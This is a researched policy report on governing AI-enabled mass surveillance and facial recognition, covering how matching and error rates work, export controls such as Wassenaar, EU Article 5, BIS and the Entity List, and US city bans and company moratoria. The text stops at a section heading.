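# Governing AI for mass surveillance and social control: the interventions and their trade-offs

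## What AI adds to surveillance and where rules can act

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population without individual suspicion. Social control is the use of information about people to reward, deter or punish their conduct. States have long done both without computers, by opening mail, keeping card files and paying informers. Artificial intelligence (AI) mainly adds scale. Software can pick out faces in a crowd, rate people from data about their behaviour and combine scattered records into a profile of each person. Police forces, border agencies, benefit offices and shops use such software, sometimes for purposes few people would object to, such as finding a missing child.

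Since 2013, governments, courts and companies have tried to restrict these techniques through export controls, bans on use, limits on data, purchasing rules and suppliers' own terms. All of these measures face a trade-off because the same camera and program can serve both acceptable and abusive purposes. A rule that removes the tool ends both uses, while one that leaves it in place relies on whoever holds it, often the state, to show restraint.

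### How facial recognition works

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes how facial recognition works. A detector finds a face in an image, crops it and shrinks it, typically to a square of 112 to 256 pixels a side. A neural network turns this small picture into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs of each person, so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates despite changes in light, pose or age. A comparator then computes a similarity score, a single number that measures how close two templates are. One possible measure treats the templates as vectors *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which approaches 1 as their directions converge.

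Developers use their own scales for the score, some running from 0 to 1 and at least one from 0 to 19,000, and a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the faces belong to the same person. A low score can mean that the faces belong to different people or that a photograph is blurred. The operator therefore has to pick a threshold, the lowest score that the system treats as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more true ones.

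The simplest task is to check one claimed identity. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares a face with one stored template. Identifying a stranger is far more demanding because it means searching many templates. If each comparison has a small chance *f* of a false match and the list holds *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f*, provided the errors are independent. (Identical twins break this assumption, because current algorithms cannot tell them apart.) To keep false alerts to one per 10,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000 images, each comparison can produce a false match only about once in 100 million times. The European Union's AI Act defines "biometric identification" against a database separately from one-to-one "biometric verification" (European Commission, *Article 3*), and its rules for high-risk systems leave verification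 out (AI Act Explorer).

Unlike facial recognition, software that guesses a person's age, sex, mood or ethnicity from a face classifies a single image without comparing it with others, as the National Academies point out. A law that mentions only recognition may therefore miss it.

Searches of many faces take two main forms. In live facial recognition, cameras film passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist on the spot. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), official guidance for police in England and Wales, defines a watchlist as a set of known reference images, normally a small part of a much larger collection. A score above the threshold triggers an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database after the event, starting from a stored image such as a frame from a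 shop camera. Criminal investigators usually set no threshold for these searches, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces even if the right person is not in the database. A human reviewer, who may be untrained or in a hurry, has to reject the wrong ones. Whether retrospective use is narrower than live use depends on how much footage exists and how many people may search it.

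### What an error rate means in a crowd

A low error rate can still produce many errors. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces in a crowd that includes 20 people on a watchlist. If the system detects 80% of those people and raises one false alert per 10,000 scans, it will produce 16 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

- True alerts: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- False alerts: 99,980 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10

In this example, nearly four in ten of the about 26 alerts point to the wrong person, even though 99.99% of the unlisted passers-by caused no alert. The College of Policing defines the false alert rate as a share of everyone who passes the camera, so an officer cannot tell from the rate alone how far to trust an alert. The example's rates are invented but roughly realistic. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from Britain's Home Office, gives 89% detection and at worst one false alert per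 6,000 faces in testing, with far fewer false alerts in practice.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how many listed people are present. If the same crowd contained two listed people instead of twenty, the system would give one or two true alerts and still about 10 false ones. Police will therefore get better results by setting up cameras where they have reason to expect wanted people than by leaving the same equipment running on an ordinary street.

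At 10 million scans a day, the same rate yields about 1,000 false alerts daily. That volume implies permanent cameras across a very large city or a country. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in all of 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Somebody has to examine each alert, or officers will stop up to 1,000 wrong people every day. Suppose raising the threshold cuts false alerts to one in 100,000 scans and detection to 60%. The system would then produce 100 false alerts a day and miss two in five listed people.

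More accurate software means fewer mistaken stops of innocent people, but it also makes tracking protesters or journalists more reliable. As the technology improves, arguments against surveillance based on error will weaken, and those about the power it gives the people who use it will become stronger.

### Scoring people and joining their records

Behavioural scoring means rating people using data about their conduct or traits to decide how to treat them. Amsterdam's welfare department built such a system, SlimmeCheck, to flag benefit applications for possible fraud. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six deployed systems, reports that developers testing SlimmeCheck found it more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had non-Western nationalities. The city dropped the system after a series of bias audits.

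Data fusion links records from separate sources to the same person and analyses them together. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, along with data from sources such as databases of second-hand cars. Advanced image analysis gathers some of the inputs, but according to Sania and colleagues, simple fixed rules determine whom the police detain, with no machine-learning prediction. A state willing to lock people up on weak grounds has little need for an accurate model, so a law requiring accuracy would not address the harm.

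In other countries, much of the data used for surveillance is for sale. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, said in a 2026 statement that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of a person's whole life. Language models can also process written text, which people used to have to read themselves.

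### Human attention as the old limit

These techniques all save labour, and the need for labour used to limit how many people anyone could watch. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to the BStU, the archive that keeps its files. East Germany had 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so there was one watcher for every 57 inhabitants, a ratio few states could afford.

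In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated that five US federal agents covertly following a suspect on foot cost $250 an hour, while a GPS tracker on the suspect's car cost 36 cents an hour over 28 days. The 28-day totals were $168,000 and $240. They drew on *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about such a tracker, in which Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani concluded that the law should replace the protection that high cost used to give. They proposed that courts treat a technique as an invasion of a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one before it, though they admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

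Their estimates leave out the cost of reviewing what a tracker records, which is the cost AI cuts most. Cities could fill their streets with cameras long before anyone could afford to have people watch all the footage. The National Academies report that one accurate face-search algorithm searches a database of 12 million entries in a few hundredths of a second on an ordinary processor. Officers still have to check alerts and make arrests, but the number of people under observation no longer depends on the number of officers.

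A government can also arrest relatively few people and still change how the rest behave. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience that lets metro passengers pay with their faces. According to reports collected by Sania and colleagues, by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and many earlier protesters described being arrested ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had begun.

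### Where a rule can act

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means to do harm and uses them, harm follows, and others respond. For surveillance, it helps to split acquisition into smaller steps, which gives seven points where a rule can act: chips, models, data, finished products, purchase, use, and remedy.

Controls on chips act furthest from the harm. A government can stop makers from selling advanced processors to certain buyers, but this does little to restrict facial recognition. The National Academies note that developers need graphics processors to train a model, while users mostly do not need them to run it, except perhaps on busy video feeds. A rule about models can work if the maker keeps the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer. It is much less effective for open-weight models,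 whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's oversight, and code for high-quality face recognition has been freely available for years.

Data rules can bar companies from collecting photographs from the web, and bar agencies from linking their databases or keeping records beyond a set period. These rules have to cover private collections as well as public ones to have much effect, since one US company, Clearview AI, claims to hold 30 billion face images from social media and other sites. Product rules can block the sale or export of a complete system of cameras, software and watchlist. Lawmakers can also bar public bodies from buying such a system, or set conditions in the contract.

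Rules on use restrict what operators may do with a surveillance system. According to the European Commission's summary, the AI Act bars police from identifying people in public spaces in real time, with narrow exceptions. Courts and regulators can also act after the event. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two live trials of facial recognition. But victims cannot bring a case over a search they never learn about, and it is hard to tell from the street whether a camera is connected to recognition software.

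A capability control restricts the means of surveillance, such as chips, models, products or linked data. A use control leaves the means available and restricts what people may do with them. The distinction is useful but it blurs, most visibly in purchasing rules. If a city forbids its police to buy facial recognition, the department loses a capability, but the product stays on the market, and the police of the next town can buy it and may run searches for their neighbours. The ban is a capability control for the department, but across the country it only restricts one user. Something similar has happened with the licence-plate cameras that the US company Flock Safety sells to neighbourhoods and businesses. Sania and colleagues describe informal sharing between private camera owners and police that gives federal agencies a way around state limits on such data. The distinction also blurs in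 suppliers' terms. A clause against mass surveillance appears to be a use control, yet a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can enforce the clause by cutting off access to the model.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer rules that act late in the chain, because whoever applies them knows more about what actually happened. Capability controls are blunt. To judge whether one is worth its price they multiply two ratios, which together amount to the harm a rule prevents divided by the value it destroys:

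(total harm of misuse ÷ total value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse stopped ÷ share of legitimate use stopped)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a surveillance product has ten legitimate buyers for each abusive one, and that an abusive buyer does five times as much harm as a legitimate buyer does good. The first ratio is then 5/10, or 0.5. A complete ban stops everyone, so the second ratio is 1 and the result is 0.5, which means the ban blocks more good than the harm it prevents. An export rule that stops 60% of abusive buyers and 20% of legitimate ones has a second ratio of 60/20, or 3. The result is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the rule is worth having.

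The formula shows why targeting matters so much, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody has a good figure, for example, for the harm done when people are too frightened to join a protest. Using the formula also requires some agreement on what counts as misuse, a term Anderljung and Hazell call contentious. A government that watches its opponents, for instance, will call that surveillance public safety.

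There is still a strong argument for capability controls. Anderljung and Hazell think these controls deserve more weight where later measures would fail, and later measures fail most predictably when the user of the system also writes or enforces the rules. For example, Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement work. Foreign governments cannot change that law, but they may be able to withhold equipment. The choice is less clear in a democracy, because courts, legislatures and the press can sometimes enforce a limit on use, and a broad capability control would also take the tool from police looking for a violent suspect or a missing child.

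### Five questions for comparing the rules

Instruments as different as a chip embargo and a city ordinance need a common set of questions before anyone can compare them:

1. What does the rule restrict?
2. How can people evade it?
3. Which legitimate uses does it cost?
4. Who enforces it, and is that body itself the user?
5. What evidence is there of its effect?

The last question is usually the hardest to answer. Officials can count the export licences they refused or the ordinances they passed, but these counts measure only their own activity. To measure effect, they would have to look for a fall in the number of people under surveillance, or in the number punished because of it. Even basic facts are scarce. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues examined, only Amsterdam's welfare check and the British police's facial recognition vans had more than limited information available about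 how they were tested.

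## Export controls on surveillance tools and their makers, 2013 to 2026

An export control requires a company to get a licence from its own government before it sells certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments long used these controls mainly to keep weapons and weapon parts from their enemies. They began applying them to surveillance tools after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when reporters traced the equipment of several repressive police forces to European companies. Security agents in Muammar Gaddafi's Libya spied on journalists with technology from the French firm Amesys, and the authorities in Bahrain probably intercepted activists' emails and text messages with a system from the German firm Trovicor (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022, *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*).

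An export rule can apply based on the type of item, the buyer's intended use or the buyer's name. Governments started with the item because their control lists for weapons already worked that way.

### The Wassenaar entries of 2013

Most Western countries take their control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and most of the EU, but not China. Its members agree by consensus which arms and dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military or security uses) should need an export licence, and each then writes the list into its own law. In December 2013 they added two entries on surveillance.

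One entry covers systems for monitoring internet traffic. It applies to a product only if the product works on a large network such as a national backbone, extracts and indexes the content passing through, and lets the operator both search for a person by identifiers such as an email address and map that person's contacts. The drafters wanted to spare ordinary network equipment, and they also excluded systems for marketing or for managing connection quality. Because the entry is so narrow, a seller may escape it by leaving out one function.

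The other entry concerns "intrusion software", the kind that spies use to get into a phone or computer. To meet the definition, software must avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The entry controls the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It does not control the software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would then be exporting it.

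Security researchers objected that the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software covered their daily work. To show that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes code that gets past a program's protections and makes it run outside instructions. Sending the details to a manufacturer or colleague in another country could then count as exporting technology for intrusion software. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to put the entry into American law. BIS received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and dropped the draft, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the wording. In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The American controls took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

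That episode helps explain why the lists contain so little. In a 2024 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta count five categories of surveillance tool added to the EU's list since 2013. They describe all five as "single-use" technology, designed specifically for police and intelligence agencies. States have been unwilling to list tools with a real civilian market, including facial recognition, for fear of disrupting the trade in legitimate security products. Agreeing on additions has also become harder. Switzerland proposed controlling services that trick phone networks into revealing a user's location, but Bromley and Maletta expected political divisions within the group to block the proposal. Germany and Spain have put another category, systems that store intercepted data for later use, on their national lists.

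### The word "covert" in EU law

The EU tried to extend export controls beyond listed items with Regulation 2021/821, its revised law on dual-use exports. Under the end-use control in Article 5, an unlisted item can require a licence if the buyer may use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. A national licensing authority can notify an exporter that a sale needs a licence. An exporter whose own checks make it "aware" of such a purpose must report this to the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

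The control covers only "cyber-surveillance items", which are products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by gathering or examining data from computer or communications networks. The European Commission explains in guidelines of October 2024 that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the item's development, though the item may have other uses. Surveillance is covert when a person "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance".

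Facial recognition fits this definition badly. The guidelines say that facial and emotion recognition that can analyse stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition. Bromley and Maletta find it hard to see how this would work for software that uses visible street cameras, which supply the footage in many of the most worrying cases. One could answer that a pedestrian who sees the camera still has no way of knowing that software is comparing faces with a watchlist, so the recognition is covert even though the camera is not. But the text doesn't settle the matter, and an exporter can reasonably argue that such software falls outside the definition.

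The awareness test also favours the seller, because the guidelines define awareness as positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A company that asks its customer few questions is less likely to acquire that knowledge, although the Commission expects exporters to assess each case. Businesses had asked for worked examples of products that might need a licence, but the Commission supplied none. It refers exporters to a manual on arms sales for judging a buyer's record, but the manual does not cover a country's past use of surveillance tools.

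Bromley and Maletta report that as of late 2024 there had been limited use of the new control in Article 5, probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. Its reach could still be considerable, because the guidelines extend the exporter's duty to components. These might include deep packet inspection, a technique for reading the content of network traffic that companies also use to detect attacks. Article 5 matters more because the EU's AI Act bans some surveillance practices inside the Union but does not stop European companies from selling the same systems elsewhere.

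### Controls on algorithms, training data and models

A customer who wants to recognise faces may not need a finished product. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI in 2026, examined when existing export controls apply to the components of an AI system. Authorities can treat these components as "software" or as "technology", and a different test applies to each. Software needs a licence if it is on a control list, or if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, which means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance described in the list.

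A basic learning algorithm almost never meets the second test, because people use it for all kinds of purposes. Training data comes closer, because developers select, label and structure it to suit the goal of the finished model. The purpose of a set of faces labelled by ethnicity, for example, is much clearer than that of unsorted photographs. The trained model is the most specific of the three. Brockmann proposes that exporters look for such signs of intention at each stage of development, but concedes that the method fails for off-the-shelf models sold for many purposes.

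These rules control software and technology through the listed items they relate to, but neither the Wassenaar nor the EU list has an item for facial recognition that could cover its datasets or models. Brockmann therefore suggests adding one, with parameters that would help to classify the data and models behind it. Even then, controls generally exempt information in the public domain, which would leave out free face-recognition code and open-weight models. Transfers over the internet also don't pass through customs, so authorities have to detect them through audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

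### The American proposal on crowd scanning

In July 2024 BIS proposed adding facial recognition directly to the export control list. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the targets as systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning" and the software that analyses and matches faces. Exporters would have needed a licence for most countries, according to lawyers in the National Law Review. BIS exempted software that only detects a person or object, and systems that check whether someone may unlock a phone, start a car or enter a building, but the lawyers still expected trouble with borderline products such as face scanners at airports. Their concern was justified because the proposed entry covered "facial recognition systems" without repeating the limit to crowds.

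BIS also rejected the distinction on which the European definition depends. It argued that cameras had become so small and easy to hide that there was no longer any effective difference between systems that need a subject's permission and those that can work in secret. This seems the better view of the technology, because a control based on whether a product was designed for covert use is poorly suited to a program that an operator can connect to any camera.

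A second part of the proposal would have required exporters to get a licence before sending anything on the US control list to a "foreign-security end user" in countries that were under a US arms embargo or a broader embargo, or were designated as sponsors of terrorism. The term covered every body with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, including municipal police, and the contractors, data centres and labour camps that did such work for them, but not fire and rescue services. BIS would have judged each application on the risk to human rights, with a presumption of denial where it found that risk unacceptable. Although the rule appeared broad, BIS expected it to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications.

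Exporters had argued in a 2020 consultation that lists are too blunt for technology with so many uses and go out of date quickly. Eleven of the 22 comments favoured controls on uses and users instead. By contrast, ten rights groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, backed the 2024 proposal and asked for further controls on remote biometric identification, according to Biometric Update's *Human rights groups want tighter US export controls for facial recognition*.

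BIS never finalized the rule and has probably abandoned it. In a summary of the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda from about September 2025, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists as withdrawn a proposal to add and remove items "controlled for crime control reasons". The entry doesn't mention facial recognition or give a rule number, but the firm had used almost the same description for a rule due in July 2024. Export Compliance Daily, in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), found a companion proposal on foreign military and intelligence users still on the agenda, and nothing on facial recognition.

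The mid-2026 agenda looked much the same. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the companion rule was pending and that a planned control on systems for monitoring telecommunications networks had moved to the long-term list, with no action expected for at least a year. So American companies faced no general licence requirement for exporting crowd-scanning software, and the remaining controls applied to named parties.

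### Xinjiang and the Entity List

The campaign in Xinjiang gave the United States its main reason to use that method against surveillance companies. China's Ministry of Public Security issued facial recognition guidelines in December 2017 that called for the detection of Uyghurs, and by 2019 police appeared to have requested this capability in at least 12 projects around the country, according to Peterson and Hoffman. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal Chinese documents, including a bulletin on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police database in Xinjiang. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

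In October 2019 BIS placed 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in this repression. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the world's two largest makers of surveillance equipment, Hikvision and Dahua; the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu; and the speech recognition firm iFlytek. By July 2024 BIS had listed 103 organisations on human rights grounds, according to its notice in the Federal Register.

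Suppliers need a licence to send a company on the list any goods, software or technology subject to US export rules, but the company itself can still do business with anyone. In the 2019 cases, BIS announced that it would presume denial of licences for most items. American products are subject to the rules wherever they are. Foreign products can be too, if American parts that would themselves need a licence for the country concerned make up enough of their value, in most cases more than 25%. For example, a Taiwanese factory that makes a $400 component with $80 of such parts, or 20%, can sell it to Hikvision without a US licence, unless a separate rule on goods made with American technology applies.

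BIS long applied a listing only to the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through a legally separate subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to close this gap. It would extend the restrictions to any firm in which listed parties have a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly, such as a company with one listed owner holding 30% and another holding 20%. BIS suspended the rule within two months, in response to trade talks with China, and moved its start to 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The law firm also found that BIS added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of 2026.

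Two other American measures restrict these companies' sales. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and three other Chinese companies, and since August 2020 it has also barred contracts with firms that use such equipment themselves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put the same five companies on its Covered List in 2021. In November 2022 it stopped approving their new telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, which cannot lawfully enter the American market without approval. A federal appeals court upheld the listing of Hikvision's and Dahua's cameras in 2024, but found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure too broad. Congress and the FCC acted to protect American networks from espionage, so the measures would help people in Xinjiang only indirectly, by reducing the companies'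 revenue.

### What surveillance purchases do for a government

Export controls on surveillance technology are worthwhile only if the technology makes repression more effective, and economists have found fairly good evidence that it does. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with the records of almost three million government contracts, and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. It then used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because fine days bring more people into the streets and police cannot control the weather. Where police had already bought more of the technology, weather that usually favours protest led to less protest than it did elsewhere.

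This is a clever way around the problem that police buy cameras where they expect trouble. One weakness is that the data on unrest come from news reports, and a government that watches people closely may also keep protests out of the news. The government would benefit whether there were fewer protests or only fewer reports of them.

*AI-tocracy* also shows that companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a facial recognition contract than before it, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. The Chinese state supplies these firms with money and large amounts of data from its own cameras, and foreign export controls don't cut off either.

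Xu Xu studied an earlier generation of technology in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Chinese counties received digital policing systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had just introduced them with changes in those that had not. Xu found that surveillance increased spending on public security and arrests of political activists, and reduced the provision of public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot identify opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, while one who can identify them can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. If that is right, surveillance also harms people whom the police never stop, and a count of wrongful arrests would understate the harm. The method assumes that the counties would otherwise have developed in parallel, but local officials who were planning a crackdown may have installed the systems sooner.

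Beraja and colleagues compiled data on 1,636 deals in AI technology between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. In an early version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), they counted 201 facial recognition deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of unrest, but the economists found no such pattern in purchases from the United States.

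By these figures, even if BIS had blocked every American deal, it would have stopped only 128 of the 329 deals by the two largest exporters, or 39%, and would have missed most of those with the governments that cause most concern. The count gives a small sale the same weight as a national system, so the share measured by size could be higher or lower. Other sellers would also be ready to replace the American ones. Peterson and Hoffman name producers in Sweden, Germany, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Japan, and note that Chinese companies have offered equipment in Latin America at a discount or for free.

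### Did the listings cut the supply?

For China, the evidence points mostly to a change of suppliers. The original suppliers were largely American, according to a 2025 Associated Press (AP) investigation based on tens of thousands of leaked emails and internal documents and interviews with more than 100 people. AP concluded that US companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state. In 2009, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor to design a national policing system. Landasoft, a Chinese company that had once been IBM's sales agent, later sold the Xinjiang police its own software, which had features similar to those of an IBM product for analysing intelligence. The companies told AP that they had complied with the law.

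An investigation based on leaks cannot establish what share of the system depended on American parts, and it tends to find the worst cases. The Landasoft case still shows a limit of export controls, because by 2019 the knowledge had moved to a Chinese company and no export licence could bring it back. The fixed rules the Xinjiang platform used to select people also run on ordinary computers.

Hikvision's accounts suggest that the listing did not stop its growth. The company reported revenue of about 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 and 92.5 billion in 2024, a rise of 60%. Net profit slipped from 12.4 billion to 12.0 billion, so its profit margin fell sharply. American restrictions may have contributed by forcing the company to find new components and closing some foreign markets, but the slowdown in the Chinese economy would have done similar damage, and the accounts do not show how much each contributed.

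Some of the listed firms kept their access to American technology. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek was renting time on advanced processors that it could not buy, and that SenseTime had obtained restricted components through intermediaries. Peterson and Hoffman had concluded a year earlier that supply chains were too opaque for anyone to tell how well sanctions and export controls were working.

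The controls changed the behaviour of American suppliers more than the law required. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024) examined US export controls on Chinese companies in general and found that American suppliers of a restricted customer became more likely to end relations with other Chinese customers, including unrestricted ones. A listing therefore works partly as a warning about other Chinese customers. American companies also bear a good part of the harm, as the affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value and their profits and employment fell.

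Controls may still be justified even if all this is true. A buyer who has to switch to a second-best supplier, redesign a product or pay an intermediary loses time and money, and this matters more for a small country with no industry of its own than for China. A licence requirement also gives officials information about who is buying, which was one of BIS's stated reasons for its 2024 proposal. A government may also have a moral reason to refuse to let its companies equip a detention campaign, even if another supplier will.

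Publicly accusing a company can also be valuable. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called the American proposal a helpful model for other countries, and governments have sometimes followed one another. Britain told its departments in 2022 to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites, and Australia began removing them the next year, both for security reasons. But the signal depends on consistency. When Washington suspended the ownership rule to ease trade negotiations, it signalled to the listed companies that the restrictions were negotiable. The withdrawal of the facial recognition rule makes the American position even harder to defend, because the United States objects to Chinese surveillance companies by name while placing no general control on its own.

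### Export controls against the five questions

All these rules restrict supply across a border. The lists of items restrict technology by what it can do, Article 5 restricts it according to the buyer's purpose, and the Entity List withholds American technology from named organisations. The rules have little effect on equipment that the police already own, unless it needs spare parts or updates from abroad.

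*Evasion.* Lawmakers can close the gap that lets buyers purchase through affiliates, as the suspended ownership rule shows. They can do much less to stop buyers from switching to a Chinese supplier or downloading free software, which are the main ways to evade controls on facial recognition.

Broadly worded export controls threaten defensive security research, as they did in 2013, and ordinary products such as airport scanners. Controls on exports to named police forces interfere much less with legitimate uses, although they may also deny those forces tools for solving ordinary crimes.

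*Enforcement.* The exporter's government enforces export controls, and it is rarely the user of the exported system. This is the controls' main advantage where the police using the system are not accountable to anyone. But these governments also have other priorities. Miller & Chevalier describes large penalties in 2025 and early 2026, including $140 million for the design software company Cadence and about $252 million for Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Both cases concerned semiconductor technology rather than surveillance specifically.

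*Evidence of effect.* The best studies show that surveillance technology strengthens repression, but they do not test whether export controls weaken it. The contract data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, the year of the Xinjiang listings. The most direct sign of an effect is a small one. AFP reported in 2024 that Hikvision had ended contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang, after BIS listed the subsidiaries involved in 2023. A proper test would measure whether the number of people the police watched or detained fell more after the listings in places that depended on the listed companies than in places that did not.

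## Bans on facial recognition in American cities, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, five months before the US government put Chinese facial recognition companies on the Entity List. Other cities followed, many during the 2020 protests over policing. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to bar police from using the technology, according to a trade association's count reported by Douglas MacMillan (2024) of the *Washington Post*.

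The number of bans appears to have hardly changed since. Yu and Wessler put it at "more than 20" in April 2026, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for bans. Some places have also relaxed their rules. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, and Virginia loosened its restrictions the same year.

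### What the ordinances forbid

San Francisco's ordinance bars city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using face recognition, which it defines as any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from their face. The definition covers both searching a million mugshots and unlocking a phone with its owner's face, but not software that only guesses a person's age or mood.

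The definition soon caused trouble because it was broad enough to cover city employees' phones. In December 2019 the city passed an amendment, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), which lets a department own a device with built-in face recognition if it needs the device for other reasons, cannot delete the function and does not use it. The amendment also softened enforcement. Anyone who wants to sue over a breach must first notify the city, and cannot sue if the city corrects the breach within 30 days. A successful plaintiff can get a court order but no damages.

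The ban does not apply to federal agencies at the airport and port, or to private businesses and residents, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal noted when the ban passed. Departments may also receive face recognition results from outsiders, as long as they did not request the results and they log what they received.

Austin's 2020 resolution covers both facial recognition technology and "information obtained" from it, with an exception for imminent danger that the city manager must approve. Portland, Oregon, went furthest by barring not only its own agencies from using the technology, but also private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. People can sue for damages of $1,000 for each day of a violation.

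### Bans and approval rules

The usual alternative to a ban is an ordinance that requires the police to get elected politicians' approval before acquiring a surveillance tool. Santa Clara County in California adopted the first in 2016. San Francisco has both kinds of rule in one chapter of its code. For tools other than face recognition, a department writes a report on the likely impact, a city committee drafts a policy and holds a public hearing, and the Board of Supervisors votes. The department needs this approval even to apply for a grant, borrow equipment or arrange to receive data regularly from a private camera owner.

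An approval rule has the advantage of covering tools that nobody has invented yet. It also suits people who think the technology is acceptable under supervision. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2019 that good oversight could ensure appropriate police use of facial recognition (statement carried in Fortune, 2019).

San Francisco's experience since then suggests that the ban has at least the advantage of durability. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which allows the police to start using a new surveillance tool immediately and submit a policy within a year. The police may then keep the tool unless the Board votes against it. Previously, they could not buy a tool unless the Board approved it. The ban on face recognition survived because it applies regardless of the rest of the chapter.

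### The company moratoria of 2020

In one week of June 2020, three large technology companies also withdrew from parts of this market. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, and extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights, which Congress has not passed.

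All three commitments are narrower than they first appeared. IBM's covers only "general-purpose" facial recognition, and in 2023 the company took a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office that would include face matching. Amazon's terms bar police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations but allow searches for missing people. In early 2024 a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, introduced face recognition for its customers in December 2025, according to a headline collected in *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, by the campaign coalition Ban the Scan. Microsoft has extended its restriction, and since 2024 it has barred US police from using the OpenAI models it hosts to perform facial recognition.

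The moratoria probably had little effect on policing, since police mostly bought from smaller specialists. Detroit's software came from DataWorks Plus, and Clearview AI kept selling throughout.

### Asking the neighbours

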